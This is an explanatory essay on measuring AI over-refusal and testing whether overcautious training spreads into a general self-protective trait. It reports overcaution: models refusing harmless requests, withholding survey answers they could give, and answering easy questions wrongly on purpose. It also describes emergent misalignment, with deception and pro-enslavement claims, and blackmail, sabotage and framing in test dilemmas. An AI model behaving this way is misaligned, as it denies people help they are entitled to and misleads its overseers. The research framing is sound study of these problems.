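*RefusalBench* tests recent models on requests about biological research. Nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but the share of harmless requests they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

The leaderboard also reports the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. This is the c − f that determined how much a learner can infer about harm from an overseer's stops. It is at least 92 percentage points for Grok 4.20 and at most nine for Kimi K2.6. A developer who looked only at dangerous requests would think the two models were similarly safe. At least in this field, a model can refuse nearly all dangerous requests while refusing few harmless ones.

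These figures apply only to biology, and the choice of test can matter as much as the choice of model. After standard safety training, Lu and colleagues' larger Qwen model answered 87% of the harmless requests in one test and 34% of those in OR-Bench. The over-refusal rate in practice depends on what users ask, so neither number can be treated as the model's overall rate.

On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a broader measure, the Safety Index. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations, including a version of OR-Bench and a test of whether refusals hold up when users try to get around them. It covers harmful requests and harmless requests on the same subjects. The index is limited to harms that nearly everyone condemns and deliberately leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, such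 as questions about bias or ideology. Over-refusal in those areas therefore won't affect a model's score.

The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the first. Models with very different amounts of over-refusal can therefore get the same score. For example, if refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90, and a model that refused 85% and answered all the harmless ones would also score 90. The share of harmless requests answered is a better measure of excess caution than the combined score.

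### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

Many AI services run filters, separate from the model, that can block requests or answers. Users may see a block as a refusal, but the model hasn't learned it, so retraining the model won't remove it.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include safety filters. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without such filters. This reflects what a determined user could do with each kind of model, but it also means that differences between the two kinds don't come only from what the models learned in training.

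Suppose a company tests its service on 1,000 harmless requests. The filter blocks 60, and the model refuses 47 of the remaining 940. The service has turned away 10.7% of the harmless requests, but the model has refused only 5% of those that reached it. If the company retrained the model and halved its refusals, the service would still turn away more than 8%. The filter would cause most of those refusals, and the company could reduce them by raising the threshold for blocking or retraining the filter on better labels.

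The 5% may also be too low, because the filter may have caught the requests the model was most likely to refuse. To find out what the model has learned, engineers can run all 1,000 requests with the filter off.

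## Whether learned caution spreads to unrelated behaviour

A chatbot that refuses harmless questions about knives may have learned only to avoid the subject of knives, or it may have learned something more general, such as to protect itself from blame whenever somebody could criticise its answer. In the second case, the same training could also make it hedge when it reviews an essay, tell users to call a professional about a dripping tap, or play down a bug in its own code.

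This second possibility is the *trait hypothesis*. A trait here means a pattern of behaviour across many kinds of task, whether or not the model feels anything. If the hypothesis is right, developers who test only the subjects their labels covered will underestimate the damage from overcautious labels.

Refusals can spread. After safety training, Xue and colleagues' model refused nearly all of a set of school maths problems, and Anthropic's early assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. But a model that had only learned to begin its answers with "I'm sorry" might do the same. The trait hypothesis predicts that a model will also protect itself in ways that never appeared in its training data.

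### Anthropic's warning

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document describing the values and behaviour it wants from them. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how Claude understands itself. They give the example of teaching Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the user. Claude might conclude that it "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person".

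This is one of their reasons for preferring good judgement, plus a few explained rules, to a long list of unexplained ones. They also consider excess caution as real a risk as harmfulness. But they present the example as something that could go wrong, not as an experimental result.

One way to understand the warning is to treat training as inference about what kind of writer produced the examples. Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely at first. A considerate writer recommends professional help in 90% of the cases where it would be useful and 10% of the cases where it wouldn't. A self-protective writer recommends it in 95% of both. One useful recommendation raises the probability that the writer is self-protective from 50% to 51%, and ten raise it to 63%. A single needless recommendation raises it from 50% to 90%.

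Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, and other kinds of writer would also fit the examples. A considerate writer might wrongly believe that every sad conversation is an emergency, or might be following an employer's rule. Engineers face the same ambiguity when a driver stops a harmless merge.

### Training on insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example of narrow training with broad effects. The researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans in response to prompts unrelated to code. The broad effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The apparent reason for writing bad code therefore seems to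 affect what a model learns from it.

This makes the trait hypothesis more plausible but doesn't settle it. Secretly giving someone unsafe code is hard to explain innocently, while a well-meaning person could easily give a needlessly cautious answer. Betley and colleagues also trained the model only on insecure code, whereas overcautious labels are usually mixed with sensible ones. If the assistant in the training data answers most questions frankly, those answers are evidence that it isn't mainly protecting itself.

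The insecure code also went against the model's earlier safety training, while examples of needless caution would reinforce it. Caution could therefore spread more easily, or the extra examples could change very little. Any spread would also be harder to notice, since a few more disclaimers attract less attention than a statement that humans should be enslaved.

### Training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far good behaviour spreads. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained versions of the model on different data and repeated the tests. The amounts below are in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

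| Added training data | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also reasoning about ethics | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% |

The AI made the right choice in all of this training data, so the difference between 15% and 3% comes mostly from the reasoning in its answers, which was part of the conversation and not a private train of thought. The advice was the least similar to the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

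Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits. Anthropic had trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas, and that model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training.

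In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

These experiments measured harmful actions, so they are only indirect evidence about excess caution. They suggest a lesson spreads further when it comes with reasons. If that is also true of bad reasons, a stock "please see a professional" may affect behaviour only on the subjects where it appeared, while an answer that dwells on who could be held responsible may affect behaviour on many others. Kim and Kim found that explaining a refusal can reduce over-refusal, but their explanations were about the harm in the request.

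*Teaching Claude Why* contains evidence that caution may not spread very far. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, and the team concluded that this left a gap when the models worked as agents with tools. If the caution Anthropic wanted did not carry over from chats to work with tools, unwanted caution might not either.

### Why some lessons stay narrow

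Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. The statement is a general assessment in a post about research plans, but it is more recent than the constitution and seems hard to reconcile with the idea that narrow training often has broad effects.

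Both can be true if a lesson spreads only when no narrow rule explains the examples. A model that sees thousands of similar tests can learn not to misbehave in tests of that kind. A model that always recommends professional help in emotional conversations can likewise learn a rule about emotional conversations rather than a general trait. Needless caution about medicines, tax, knives and ladders would be harder to explain with one narrow rule. If this is right, a few overcautious annotators who work on every subject might do more to create a trait than one strict policy on a single subject. This is a guess, although Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training carried over better to their dilemmas.

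Some alignment training generalises. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on larger models. But in each case, the researchers tested whether a method reduced the problem it targeted. The trait hypothesis requires broader generalisation, for example from needless referrals to a doctor to hiding mistakes in code.

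Earlier training can also change what a model learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. So if two companies used different documents, the same overcautious labels might make one company's model self-protective and give the other's only a harmless quirk.

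### Survey answers that models withheld

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, found caution where developers probably didn't intend it. They asked 26 models to answer 864 survey questions for people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, then compared the answers with 1.53 million real survey responses. Telling someone what people in Algeria think about gender equality is usually harmless, but the models often declined to answer such questions.

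The team measured the effect of this caution by subtracting the refusal rate on 47 ordinary questions, such as how important family is, from the rate on 29 sensitive ones, on subjects such as domestic violence and religious tolerance. The average difference was 7.3 percentage points.

Three people checked a random sample of 500 responses that an AI judge had marked as refusals. They found that 27% contained an answer, often after a long disclaimer. The team then corrected the rest using a set of rules that mostly agreed with the human checkers. After the corrections, the average adverse effect fell to 6.2 points, and 19 of the 26 models still showed one. Two long-winded models accounted for the entire fall.

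The models often seemed able to answer the questions they refused. When a model refused, the researchers measured the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on the sensitive questions, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave openly. The researchers call this pattern the *alignment veto*. One model with 32 billion parameters refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after training on example answers, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give became no less accurate.

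This shows caution spreading from dangerous requests to harmless questions, but only to those on related subjects. Hidden answers were no more accurate than open ones on the 788 moderately sensitive questions or, on average, on a wider set of 222 questions that AI judges had rated as sensitive. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the veto applies to the narrow range of topics that safety training targets. That fits a list of subjects to avoid better than a general trait of caution.

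The 6.2-point figure doesn't rule out a general trait of caution, however, because subtracting refusals of ordinary questions also removes any caution that affects every question equally. If training made a model refuse ten more questions in every 100, whatever the subject, the measured difference would stay the same. Extra refusals on sensitive questions aren't inevitable either, since GPT-5 had almost none and gave the most accurate answers to those questions.

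### Comparing justified and needless caution

A direct test of the trait hypothesis would train models on the same cautious answers and vary only whether the caution was necessary. Engineers could write 2,000 questions about medicines, each in two versions that differ by one detail. In one pair, a user asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache and either mentions kidney disease or doesn't. The engineers would then train three copies of the same model:

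1. The first sees the risky versions, and learns to prefer "Please ask your doctor first" to a direct answer.
2. The second sees the harmless versions, and learns the same preference.
3. The third sees the harmless versions, and learns to prefer the direct answer.

The first model would learn from justified stops, the second from false positives, and the third would serve as a control. All three would also train on the same ordinary instructions. The engineers would then compare how the models handle tasks unrelated to medicine, such as reviewing an essay, fixing a tap or reporting a mistake in their own code.

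| What training teaches | First model on unrelated tasks | Second model on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A subject to avoid | Same as the control | Same as the control |
| A habit of cautious wording | More cautious than the control | More cautious, by about as much |
| A self-protective trait | About the same as the control | More cautious than the control |

A result like the last row could also occur if the second model had learned to overestimate how dangerous the world is, which would be closer to a misconception than to self-protection. To test which explanation is right, the engineers could keep the risk of a task the same and change who is answerable for it, for example by telling the model that a manager has already accepted responsibility. A self-protective model should then hedge less, while one that overestimates danger should hedge as much as before.

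Researchers could also add reasons to the needlessly cautious answers. They would train one model on answers that give a false medical reason and another on answers that mention the risk of blame. If only the second model became more cautious on unrelated topics, the apparent motive would matter, as it did for models trained on insecure code.

A model can withhold help by giving a wrong answer as well as by refusing, so counting phrases like "I can't help" isn't enough to measure whether caution has spread. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 easy two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Weakening a single internal feature linked to refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. Some of the withholding may have been justified,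 given the stated intent.

The effect might also be small. If the control hedged needlessly on 5% of unrelated tasks and the second model on 8%, the engineers would need about 1,060 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

Finally, they should test each model under more than one name. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of what it had learned seemed to be tied to the name Claude. A self-protective trait might be tied to a name too, and a test that used only one name could miss the trait or make it look more general than it is.
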